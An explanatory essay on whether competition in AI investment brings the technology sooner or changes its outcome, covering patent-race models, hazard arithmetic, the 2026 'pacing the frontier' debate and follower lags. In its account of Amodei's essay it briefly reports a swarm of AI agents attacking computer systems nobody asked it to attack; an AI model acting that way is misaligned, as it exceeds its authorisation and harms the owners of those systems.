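# Does Competition in AI Investment Bring Technology Sooner or Change Its Outcome?

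## What it means to bring a technology forward or to change where it leads

Competitive AI investment is money that companies and states spend on AI development partly to get ahead of rivals or keep up with them. It can make a technology arrive earlier than it otherwise would. It can also change what the technology finally leads to: how safe it is, what kind of system it is, who controls it, and whether a catastrophe occurs. These two effects call for different evidence and may differ greatly in importance, so anyone judging an investment, a regulation or an agreement to slow down needs to estimate them separately.

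### One race, told three ways

Suppose three companies are working on an AI system that could do most of the work of a research laboratory. If they did not compete, the first such system would appear in 2036, with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe from which society would never recover. These numbers are invented.

In one version, rivalry brings the system forward to 2034 and changes nothing else, including its design, its owners and the 5 percent risk. People get the benefits and the disruption two years sooner. Without rivalry, the world gets the system in 2036 and follows the same course two years later.

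In another version, rivalry leaves the date at 2036, but the companies move staff from testing to product work. This raises the risk to 8 percent, so three more out of a hundred such worlds end badly. Waiting does not remove this difference, because the two histories never converge.

Rivalry may also do both, so that the system arrives in 2034 with a risk of 8 percent. The assessor then has to work out how much of the added risk comes from the earlier arrival. If two more years of testing would have brought the risk down to 6 percent, two of the three added percentage points come from the haste, and the third comes from something else, such as a cheaper and less safe design.

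The baseline is what would have happened without the investment or rivalry being assessed. Acceleration means reaching the same technology earlier than in the baseline. An outcome change is a difference in what the technology leads to that remains after the baseline has had time to catch up. It can be an improvement; for example, a careful company that gets ahead may set a standard that others then have to meet. It can also concern power rather than safety. If the winner of 2034 has only two good years before equal competitors appear, that is acceleration. If customers and governments have by then become too dependent on the winner to leave, the outcome has changed. This is lock-in, a state in which an early choice or lead becomes too hard to reverse.

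### The answer depends on the baseline

"Without the rivalry" can mean several things, and the answer differs for each. The table compares three baselines with the version of the case in which the system arrives in 2034 with a risk of 8 percent.

| What the baseline removes | Arrival in the baseline | Risk in the baseline | Acceleration | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three companies | 3 months later | 7.75% | 3 months | 0.25 points |
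| The rivalry, but not the spending | Same date | 7% | None | 1 point |
| The rivalry and the spending it caused | 2 years later | 5% | 2 years | 3 points |

If one company closes, its engineers and investors mostly move to the other two, and the system arrives only slightly later. If the three companies merge into one project with the same total budget, they stop duplicating each other's work but also lose the pressure to hurry. The table is based on the assumption that these effects on the date cancel out. The merged project can use the safer design, which removes one point of risk, but it has no more time for testing. It regains the two years only if the extra spending also disappears.

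A chief executive who says that others would carry on if the company stopped is using the single-company baseline, while a critic who blames the race for two years of haste is using the baseline without the spending. They may both be right. The three single-company figures, of three months each, add up to nine months rather than two years because each removal leaves two companies to fill the gap. It is a mistake to apply an estimate made on one baseline to a decision that concerns another. The single-company figure suits a company that is thinking of stopping alone, but it is of little use for judging a common rule, meaning one limit on development that binds every developer at once.

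### Where the question comes from

Economists approached this question through patent races, in which several firms spend on research and the first to finish takes most of the reward. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace this literature from models from 1979 and 1980, which relate market structure to the speed of research, to later ones in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress. They point out that none of these models includes the possibility that one firm's research causes a disaster for everyone. The models help explain when an invention arrives, but they are much less useful for explaining where it leads.

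Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay loses a great deal of potential well-being. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people who want the greatest total well-being should try to maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. In May 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed adjusting this argument to distinguish speeding up development from changing its trajectory. EA Forum's *Trajectory change* defines such a change as a persistent difference in total value at every point in the long-term future, which includes extinction and smaller lasting differences. Beckstead argues that if humanity's future potential matters most, and some actions can be expected to shift the trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount, then that shift mainly determines which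 action is best.

That conclusion depends largely on the "if", since someone who cares chiefly about people now alive may place a very high value on getting medicine two years earlier. The distinction also isn't sharp, because a change of speed can itself alter the trajectory, as haste did in the invented case.

### Tools for putting numbers on it

A **hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Suppose a system could cause a catastrophe at a rate of 2 percent a year. Over ten years, this adds up to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.2. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or 18.1 percent. This is slightly less than 20 percent because a catastrophe can occur in year nine only if none occurred in the first eight. The gap between H and the probability grows as the rate rises. At 10 percent a year for ten years, H is 1 and the probability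 is 63 percent. The same arithmetic applies to inventions. If a breakthrough has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is ten years, and doubling the rate cuts it to five.

State risk accrues for as long as a given level of technology exists. Transition risk, which some papers call step risk, comes from moving to a new level. Suppose a dangerous period carries a state risk of 1 percent a year. Getting through it in ten years carries a 9.5 percent chance of disaster, and getting through it in five carries a 4.9 percent chance, so moving faster reduces the risk. If the danger instead comes from five upgrades, each with a 2 percent chance of disaster, the total chance is 9.6 percent at any pace, unless haste makes each upgrade more dangerous.

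State risk continues during a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard rate depends on how far the frontier, the most advanced level of capability any developer has reached, is above a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier rises by one unit a year, the threshold rises by half a unit a year, and each unit of distance adds 4 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate. After four years of racing from a level start, the distance is two units and the cumulative hazard H is 0.16. If everyone then stops, the threshold takes four more years to reach the frontier, and H rises by another 0.16. The chance of disaster over the eight years is 27 percent. Without the pause, it would have been 47 percent.

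**Discounting** means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a rate of 3 percent a year, $100 in two years counts as $94 today, and $100 in fifty years counts as $22. A hazard rate, the yearly chance that something goes wrong and prevents the benefit, has the same effect as raising the discount rate. With a 2 percent hazard rate added, the $100 in fifty years counts as $8.

An **externality** is an effect on others that the person or company causing it does not take into account. Suppose that by hurrying, a company gains $5 billion but adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that would cost it $200 billion and everyone else $20 trillion. The company's expected loss is $2 billion, so it still profits from hurrying, but the expected loss to everyone else is $200 billion. This is a hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls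 on others. A related problem is business stealing, in which some of a company's gain comes at a rival's expense. If a company earns $10 billion by finishing first and $8 billion of that would otherwise have gone to a rival, society is only $2 billion better off.

An **equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with two firms, one slightly ahead. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit rate. If it races at once, they are worth 0.3448, so it races. If the rival instead responded to the slowdown by slowing down too once it had caught up, the leader's future profits would be worth about 0.370 under the same assumptions. Racing and slowing down are both equilibria in this example, with the same firms and the same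 danger, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The model is simple, with two firms that can see each other's progress, but it shows that firms may be in a race without preferring it.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

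On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as intended) before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown pointless because researchers could not learn much about the danger from models that weak. He therefore argues that delay can change the outcome, depending on when the extra time comes and how people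 use it.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Critics responded just as quickly. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that adversaries without such scruples would catch up, and suspected the companies of seeking regulation that would favour them.

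Other critics worried less about China than about who would own the technology. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market (WKAR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). He estimated that the institute's own model was about six months behind the leaders. Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suggested that the big American companies wanted relief from competing with each other and protection from China.

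The two objections concern different parts of an assessment. Sacks disputes the baseline, arguing that if only some developers slow down, others will build the technology almost as soon. Bellamy and Doctorow warn that a slowdown might itself change the outcome by locking in the current leaders. A common rule that included China would answer Sacks's objection but not the worry about incumbents.

Amodei concedes much of the point about China. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In a passage from his November follow-up, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is at best the low end of the "year or two" he hoped to gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that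 very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. The disagreement depends on how much risk each additional year of slowdown removes, which nobody has measured.

Companies have so far found it easier to endorse a slowdown than to carry one out. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Because rivals are only a few months behind, a pause by one company may delay the frontier by less time than the pause lasts. Shared limits are meant to avoid this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits on measured capability, and cross each one only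 when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Unlike a fixed pause, this rule would tie the delay to progress in safety. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presenting the company's own data and raising doubts about the main measure.

### The order of work

An assessor can take these questions in four steps. The first is to choose the baseline that fits the decision and estimate how much sooner the technology arrives. The second is to estimate the outcome with the date held fixed, which isolates the effect of rivalry on design, safety and control. The third is to let the date move and ask whether speed itself raises or lowers the danger. The fourth is to value the results, which comes last because it depends on the earlier estimates and because opinions about how much future people count should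 not influence estimates of fact. In the invented case, measured against a world without the rivalry or its spending, the first three steps give two years of acceleration, one percentage point of added risk from the cheaper design and two from haste. The assessor then has to decide whether having the system two years sooner is worth a three-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything that would have come after.

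## Modelling how rivalry brings an invention forward

Economists have modelled competition to invent since the 1960s. Their simplest models concern a single invention that is the same whoever makes it, so they can show only how much sooner competition produces it and what getting it sooner is worth.

### Moving too early

Barzel's *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) studied rivals who know what an innovation will earn and choose only when to make it. The first to move keeps all the later profit. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) retold the model as a story about farmland, with Barzel's figures slightly altered. A farmer in the East earns 200 a year. The same resources on an empty plot in the West would earn 200 in year 0, with earnings 10 higher for each year after that and 10 lower for each year before. The western plot earns less than the eastern farm before year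 0, so the best plan is to stay in the East until then and then move.

If the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, a farmer who waits that long will lose it to someone else. A farmer who moves one year early loses 10 and secures a surplus worth 1,100 in year 0, at a discount rate of 10 percent. Another farmer would therefore be willing to move two years early, and another three. This stops at ten years, because a farmer who moves then loses 100 in the first year, 90 in the next and so on down to 10, and with interest these losses also come to 1,100. The farm starts ten years too soon, and the losses of those years cancel the whole surplus. When returns grow by the same amount each year, as they do here, the head start in years is one divided by the discount rate, so at 5 percent it would be twenty years.

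The result depends on how the winner gets the prize. If the government auctions the plot in advance, the buyer pays for the surplus in the price and then has no reason to hurry. But nobody can auction an invention before someone has imagined it, which is why Haddock defends patents that expire. A shorter patent is a smaller prize, so inventors will accept smaller losses to get it and will start later. In 1977, Kitch replied to Barzel in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* that a patent can serve the same purpose as an auction. If the patent office grants it early, while the idea is still rough, the race ends and the holder can develop the idea at a sensible pace. The same rivals might therefore bring an invention forward by ten years or hardly at all, depending on when ownership becomes secure.

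### Racing without knowing who will finish first

Barzel's model assumes that rivals know exactly when they will finish, which real researchers don't. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, made the finishing date uncertain. Each of several identical firms decides at the start how much to spend, and spending more gives it a higher hazard rate of success. The first firm to finish takes a fixed prize, and the others lose what they spent. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept most of this model but had firms spend year by year and stop as soon as one of them wins.

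Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also asked how many firms would join such a race and how much risk they would take. They found that competition in research can raise innovation above what is best for society, and that firms may research too fast while taking too few risks. They also found that, under some conditions, a monopolist gains by inventing first to keep competitors out. In that case the threat of a rival alone speeds up research, even though an observer would see only one company.

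In Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), firms can change their effort over time. They build up knowledge, and each additional piece is equally likely to be the one that completes the invention. The winner receives a reward, and the others immediately copy the invention at no cost and receive a reward no larger than the winner's. If nobody has succeeded by a fixed final date, all the firms give up.

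### A race with numbers

The easiest version to calculate holds each firm's effort constant. If N firms each have a hazard rate of h a year, their combined rate is Nh, and the expected wait until one of them finishes is 1/(Nh) years.

The probability that no firm has finished by time t is e^(−Nht). If none has, each firm finishes at rate h, and a prize of V received at time t is worth Ve^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate. Multiplying these three terms and integrating over all future times shows that each firm's expected prize is worth hV/(Nh + r) today.

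Society does not care which firm wins. If the invention is worth V to society too, a race between N firms is worth NhV/(Nh + r). What the last firm adds is the difference between this and the value of a race with one firm fewer, which comes to:

hrV / [(Nh + r)((N − 1)h + r)]

Dividing the firm's expected prize by this gain gives 1 + (N − 1)h/r. The table shows the results for h = 0.1 a year, r = 0.05 and a hypothetical prize of $100 billion, before costs.

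| Firms in the race | Expected arrival | Expected prize of the newest firm | Society's gain from that firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | $66.7bn | $66.7bn | 1 |
| 2 | 5 years | $40.0bn | $13.3bn | 3 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | $28.6bn | $5.7bn | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | $22.2bn | $3.2bn | 7 |
| 5 | 2 years | $18.2bn | $2.0bn | 9 |

The fifth firm brings the expected arrival forward from 2.5 years to 2. This half-year is an average, because the fifth firm changes the date only if it wins, which happens one time in five. The invention then comes 2.5 years sooner, on average, than the other four would have delivered it. But when the fifth firm wins, the prospect of a later success by one of the others was already worth eight-ninths of the prize (0.4/0.45), so the fifth firm adds only the remaining ninth. The same share applies to its expected prize of $18.2 billion. The other $16.2 billion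 is business stealing, since it comes from the four rivals, whose expected prizes each fall from $22.2 billion to $18.2 billion.

Whether the fifth firm should stay out depends on how it pays to compete, as well as on the ratio of nine. If joining the race costs $10 billion at the start, the firm expects a profit of $8.2 billion while society loses $8.0 billion. If each firm instead spends $5 billion a year until somebody wins, the fifth expects to spend $9.1 billion in today's money and make a profit of $9.1 billion. Society also gains $1.0 billion, because the race ends sooner and the other four stop spending sooner.

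A common mistake is to treat a company's expected reward as the value of the acceleration it causes. Anyone who estimates that value by multiplying the value of the technology by the company's chance of inventing it first makes this mistake. The size of the error depends heavily on the discount rate, because the less people mind waiting, the less they gain from an earlier date. With five firms, the expected reward is 5 times the value of the acceleration at a discount rate of 10 percent and 21 times at 2 percent.

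### Whether more rivals make each firm try harder

In the table, the first four firms don't change their behaviour when a fifth enters. In practice they would probably react, and the predicted reaction differs between models. Loury finds that each firm spends less as rivals join, but the total still rises, so the invention arrives earlier. Lee and Wilde find that each firm spends more.

The disagreement comes from the timing of the costs. If A is the combined hazard rate of a firm's rivals, a firm that spends x in Loury's model expects a profit of hV/(A + h + r) − x. More rivals make A larger and reduce the expected prize, but the cost stays the same, so spending becomes less attractive. In Lee and Wilde's model the expected profit, leaving aside any fixed cost of entry, is (hV − x)/(A + h + r). More rivals reduce the expected cost as well as the expected prize, because the race will probably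 end sooner and the firm can then stop paying. The firm is also more likely to fall behind, and it can respond by working faster.

An example shows how much this affects the date. The prize and discount rate are the same as before, and a firm must spend four times as much to double its hazard rate. Research productivity is set separately for each way of paying, so that each of five competing firms ends up with a hazard rate of 0.1.

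| | 2 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying at the start: spending per firm | $12.2bn | $8.7bn | $7.4bn |
| Paying at the start: expected arrival | 3.9 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| Paying yearly: spending per firm | $3.2bn a year | $4.3bn a year | $4.5bn a year |
| Paying yearly: expected arrival | 5.9 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

The fifth firm brings the invention forward by about four months when firms pay their costs at the start, because the others cut back, and by about seven months when they pay yearly, because the others speed up. The calculation that held each firm's effort constant gave six months. To estimate how one more competitor would change the date, an assessor therefore needs to know which costs the others could still avoid. Specialised buildings and equipment are closer to the upfront costs in Loury's model, while salaries and rented computers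 are closer to the yearly costs in Lee and Wilde's.

Reinganum considers yearly costs more realistic, since firms can and would stop spending once a rival has the patent. With such costs, Reinganum finds that each firm works harder as rivals join, but only if the patent keeps all imitators out. When others can copy, a new competitor also reduces the reward for inventing. In one of Reinganum's examples, the innovator and its imitators all earn the same, and each firm's reward is 4/(n + 1)² of the value of a full patent, where n is the number of firms. That is 44 percent with two firms and 11 percent with five. Each firm then does less research as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit of very many firms, no firm finds research worthwhile. More competition can therefore delay an invention if copying is quick and cheap and the firms that share the market compete its profits away.

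### Earlier than a planner would choose

Lee and Wilde dispute Loury's finding about effort but not his conclusion that each firm invests more than is best for society. To measure the excess, economists compare the race with the choices of a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the largest total benefit. For the five firms in the table that pay yearly, a planner would spend about $0.7 billion a year on each instead of $4.5 billion, and the invention would be expected in 5.2 years instead of 2. After costs, the planner's approach is worth $65.6 billion, compared with $50.0 billion for the race. Rivalry brings the invention forward by more than three years, but in this example the extra speed costs $15.6 billion more than it is worth.

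A single company that owned all five laboratories would make the same choice as the planner, since it would have no rivals to take business from. The planner is therefore a reasonable baseline for a case in which the competitors merge and are free to cut their spending. It is the wrong baseline for deciding whether one of the five should leave, because the other four would still be racing. Their expected arrival time is 2.6 years, much closer to the 2 years for five laboratories than to the planner's 5.2.

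These examples depend on particular formulas for how spending turns into success. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, drops those formulas and lets each firm choose any pattern of probabilities over possible breakthrough dates, including some chance of never succeeding. A firm might choose a small chance of success next year and a large one in ten years, or the reverse. Every pattern has a cost. Whitmeyer proves that breakthroughs come earlier in equilibrium than a planner would choose, in the sense that at every date a given firm is at least as likely to have already succeeded in the race as under the planner.

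This is because, as in the race with five firms, a firm that succeeds first counts the whole prize, while the planner subtracts what the quickest rival would have delivered later anyway. The proof assumes that firms are identical and succeed independently, that the first to succeed takes the entire prize, and that the planner gives every firm the same plan. It also assumes that raising the chance of success by a given deadline does not, on the whole, get cheaper as that chance rises, and that immediate success costs more than the prize is worth.

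The theorem gives the direction of the difference between the two dates but not its size. The race could be too fast by a week or by ten years, or the two dates could be the same. The theorem also assumes that the invention is worth exactly what the winner receives, a premise rejected in much of the economics of innovation.

### When inventors do too little

New knowledge is expensive to create and almost free to copy, and later inventors build on it without paying. These benefits to others, called spillovers, and the difficulty of insuring against failed research suggest that competitive markets will produce too little innovation, as Bryan and Williams explain in their 2021 survey *Innovation*. Racing and business stealing push toward too much, and theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

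In the race with five firms, suppose spillovers make the invention worth more to society than the $100 billion prize. Each firm's contribution to society grows in proportion, while its own expected prize stays the same. The first firm then has too little reason to invest, however small the spillovers. The fifth firm's expected prize equals its contribution to society only when the invention is worth nine times the prize. When the firms also choose how hard to work and pay for that work each year, arrival in two years is the best pace if the invention is worth $540 billion to society, or 5.4 times the prize. The five firms go too fast if it is worth less than that and too slowly if it is worth more.

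Estimates from real economies mostly suggest that spillovers outweigh racing and business stealing. Bryan and Williams conclude that, even after allowing for both of these, research returns much more to society than to the firms that pay for it. They cite a calculation by Jones and Summers, who first assume that domestic research causes all economic growth and find a social return of up to 67 percent a year. After adjusting for other sources of growth, delays and health benefits that national income leaves out, Jones and Summers still find a return of at least 20 percent.

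A firm can gain from another's research if they work on similar technology, and can lose from it if they sell to the same customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated the two effects separately by measuring how close firms were in technology and in their markets. They put the social return on research at 55.0 percent, about 2.7 times the private return of 20.7 percent. Lucking and colleagues later used the same approach and found a social return of 57.7 percent and a private return of 13.6 percent.

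*Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, October 2026) revises the way these returns are calculated and finds a ratio of 6.24 for American firms that hold patents. The earlier method counts the full price of sales taken from rivals as part of the innovator's private return. Okumura objects that a firm which sets its own output has already expanded to the point where selling a little more adds nothing to its profit, because it would have to lower its price and the loss on existing sales would cancel the gain. The captured sales are therefore worth much less to the firm than their price. Applied to the same economy, the earlier method gives a ratio of 2.62. Most of the rise to 6.24 comes from a lower estimate of what firms gain, so it is not evidence that research benefits society more than twice as much as economists thought.

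Okumura also finds that the case for supporting research by small competitors depends entirely on spillovers. When a firm with less than 5 percent of its market innovates successfully, it draws workers away from larger rivals whose output is worth more relative to its cost. Without spillovers, between 91 and 97 percent of these small firms' research spending returns less to society than it costs, depending on how firms compete. With the estimated spillovers included, the social return exceeds the cost for 99.7 percent of the research done by firms that produce spillovers.

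For ordinary research, the evidence is against assuming that competition makes firms invest too much. But these results are averages over many firms and projects, most of which are not close races for the same prize. A new medicine that does nearly the same as an existing one may take most of the market and add little, while a basic technique that every laboratory can use may add far more than its inventor earns. Assessing a particular technology therefore requires knowing how many rivals are close to the same result and how much others could learn from it. The published ratios already allow for business stealing, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

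### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the prize is fixed and goes to one winner. Tom Lee, who co-wrote the 1980 model, had already called both assumptions unrealistic in his doctoral thesis, *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development* (Lee, 1978). He points out that the profit from a cheaper production method depends on how much the firm already produces and on how customers respond to lower prices. A firm may also earn a good deal by coming second. It then has less to fear from losing and will keep spending after a rival wins, so the savings in the example with yearly costs disappear.

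Most of the models also assume that past work does not affect a firm's chance of success, so a firm that has researched for ten years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that spends the same amount and started today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in such models no firm can pull ahead, so they all compete hard until the end. In some models without uncertainty, by contrast, even a tiny lead keeps the rival out, and the leader can then behave like a monopolist. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner an invention will arrive when one firm has a lead that the others cannot close.

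The firms in these models also choose only how fast to work, whereas real competitors may change their line of research in response to rivals, which can change what gets invented. The models also leave out any shared danger. In the worked race, the fifth firm adds $2.0 billion for society before costs, but an added one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $20 trillion disaster would cancel that benefit.

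## Estimating how much sooner AI arrives because of competition

The racing models calculate arrival dates from hazard rates, but nobody can observe an AI company's hazard rate. An assessor can instead measure how far rivals trail each other, how fast computing power grows, and how capability has responded to that growth. The gap between rivals gives a first estimate of how much sooner AI arrives because one developer takes part. To estimate the effect of rivalry across the whole industry, an assessor has to work out how much investment it adds and how much sooner that investment brings AI.

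### How far behind the followers are

If the leading developer vanished, the nearest follower would reach the same capability later. The follower's lag is therefore a first estimate of how much sooner the leader makes that capability arrive. For a developer in third place, the estimate is zero, because others would get there first anyway.

The best-documented lag is between closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score to the release of each major open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on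 December 1. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag varies a good deal over time and between tests. It ranges from 2.2 to 9.8 months in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, with the widest gap in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably the safer estimate for a capability that no benchmark yet measures.

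Lags calculated from release dates can also mislead. Kimi's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 by December 3 only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag at release better measures how quickly followers catch up. Neither figure includes the months that a company may keep a finished model to itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's average of seven months between American and Chinese models and adds two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer.

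A lag in months also measures how long the leader took to cover the gap, and the follower may need a different amount of time. Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponds to 8 points on its capability index. A follower that gains 1 point a month needs eight months to cover them, even if the leader took four.

The open-weight lag is a suitable measure when the baseline is that all the closed developers stop. If only one stops, its nearest rival is probably another closed developer. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace, so the relevant lag for either is mostly the gap between them, which may be much shorter than four months.

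### Why the lag is only a first estimate

Companies that are behind can learn from the leaders by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. They can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that work, or hire people who know them. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

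If this is right, Chinese developers working alone would be 13 or 14 months behind today's frontier, and the visible lag shows only half of how much sooner AI arrives because of the American companies. But the evidence on distillation is thin, and ChinaTalk suspects that other kinds of copying matter too. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If those defences hold and the lag doesn't grow, copying mattered less than IFP thinks.

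Leaders also put pressure on followers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's commentary on Amodei's November follow-up, argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race as well. If so, the followers would slow down without Anthropic, and the lag again understates the leader's effect. But the leader also takes up engineers, chips and investors that its rivals would otherwise use, so the lag may overstate its effect.

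Suppose a leader will reach some goal in 24 months and its follower in 27, a lag of three months. Now suppose the leader didn't exist, and use invented percentages for the effects on the follower. With no one to copy, the follower would work 20 percent more slowly and need 34 months. It could hire the staff and rent the chips the leader would have used, which would make it 15 percent faster and bring the time down to 29 months. With no one ahead of it, it would also feel less pressure and slow by 10 percent, which would bring the time back up to 33 months. The leader therefore saves almost nine months, nearly three times the lag. If the extra staff and chips made the follower 40 percent faster instead, and the pressure stayed the same, the follower would finish in 24 months and the leader would save no time.

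### Whether someone else would have got there

The lag is informative only if the follower is working toward the same technology. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such multiple discoveries are the norm in science, and that many apparent exceptions arose because other researchers gave up when they heard that someone had beaten them.

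Duplicated inventions are fairly good evidence that a single inventor is replaceable. They are much weaker evidence that an invention would have come without the rest of the field, since people who make the same discovery usually draw on the same earlier work and often on the same sources of money. Lists of duplicated inventions also leave out those that nobody duplicated. The history therefore supports the view that AI would arrive only slightly later without one company, but it is little help in estimating the delay without the spending of all of them.

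Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) collects reasons for caution about the claim that transformative AI must come. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini also contrast writers who regard a radical transformation as certain with Bostrom, who says it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible.

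They also argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. A company invests because it expects its rivals to build the technology, and the rivals cite that investment as proof that the technology is coming.

An assessor can account for the chance that nobody else would build a technology soon by using a range of dates for when it would arrive without the leading developer. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a follower would deliver it six months later, and a 10 percent chance that nobody would for ten years. The average delay is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.45 years. More than two-thirds of that delay comes from the unlikely ten-year case, which an estimate based only on the follower's six-month lag would leave out.

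### From money to computing power

An estimate for the whole industry has to start from spending, because no follower remains outside the industry to measure. Competition brings in more money to buy chips and buildings, which developers use to run experiments and train models, and each of these steps takes time.

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to obtain computing power at different scales. A developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the project may need its own power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, it needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

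In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI's estimate from that year is around 2035 because of the longer waits. Investors lengthen the process further because they prefer to see what one generation of models earns before paying for a much larger one.

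Money that rivalry adds in 2026 may therefore mainly affect what developers can train in 2028 or later, rather than the models they release in 2026. Rivalry can also shorten the delay between investment and training. Elon Musk's company xAI decided to buy its own chips so that it could train its model sooner, and it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Building one typically takes one to two years.

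### From computing power to capability

Better methods let developers get more from the same hardware. **Effective compute** is the number of operations used, multiplied by how productive each operation is relative to the start. If the number of operations grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms make each one three times as productive, effective compute grows twelvefold.

Those are reasonable round figures for recent years, though estimates of algorithmic progress differ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold. *METR Time Horizons* cites a three- to fourfold annual increase in computing power.

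Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes later stages of training as well as the initial one, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Someone who tracks the frontier by the size of training runs could therefore miss much of its movement. Computing power still matters, because developers also use a great deal of it in the experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan ranks it among the most important resources for AI research.

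### A goal 1,000 times away

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the wait is ln 1,000 / ln 12, or 2.8 years. Suppose also that without rivalry hardware would grow only twofold a year, which is half the growth rate because two years of doubling equal one year of fourfold growth. If algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the wait is 3.9 years.

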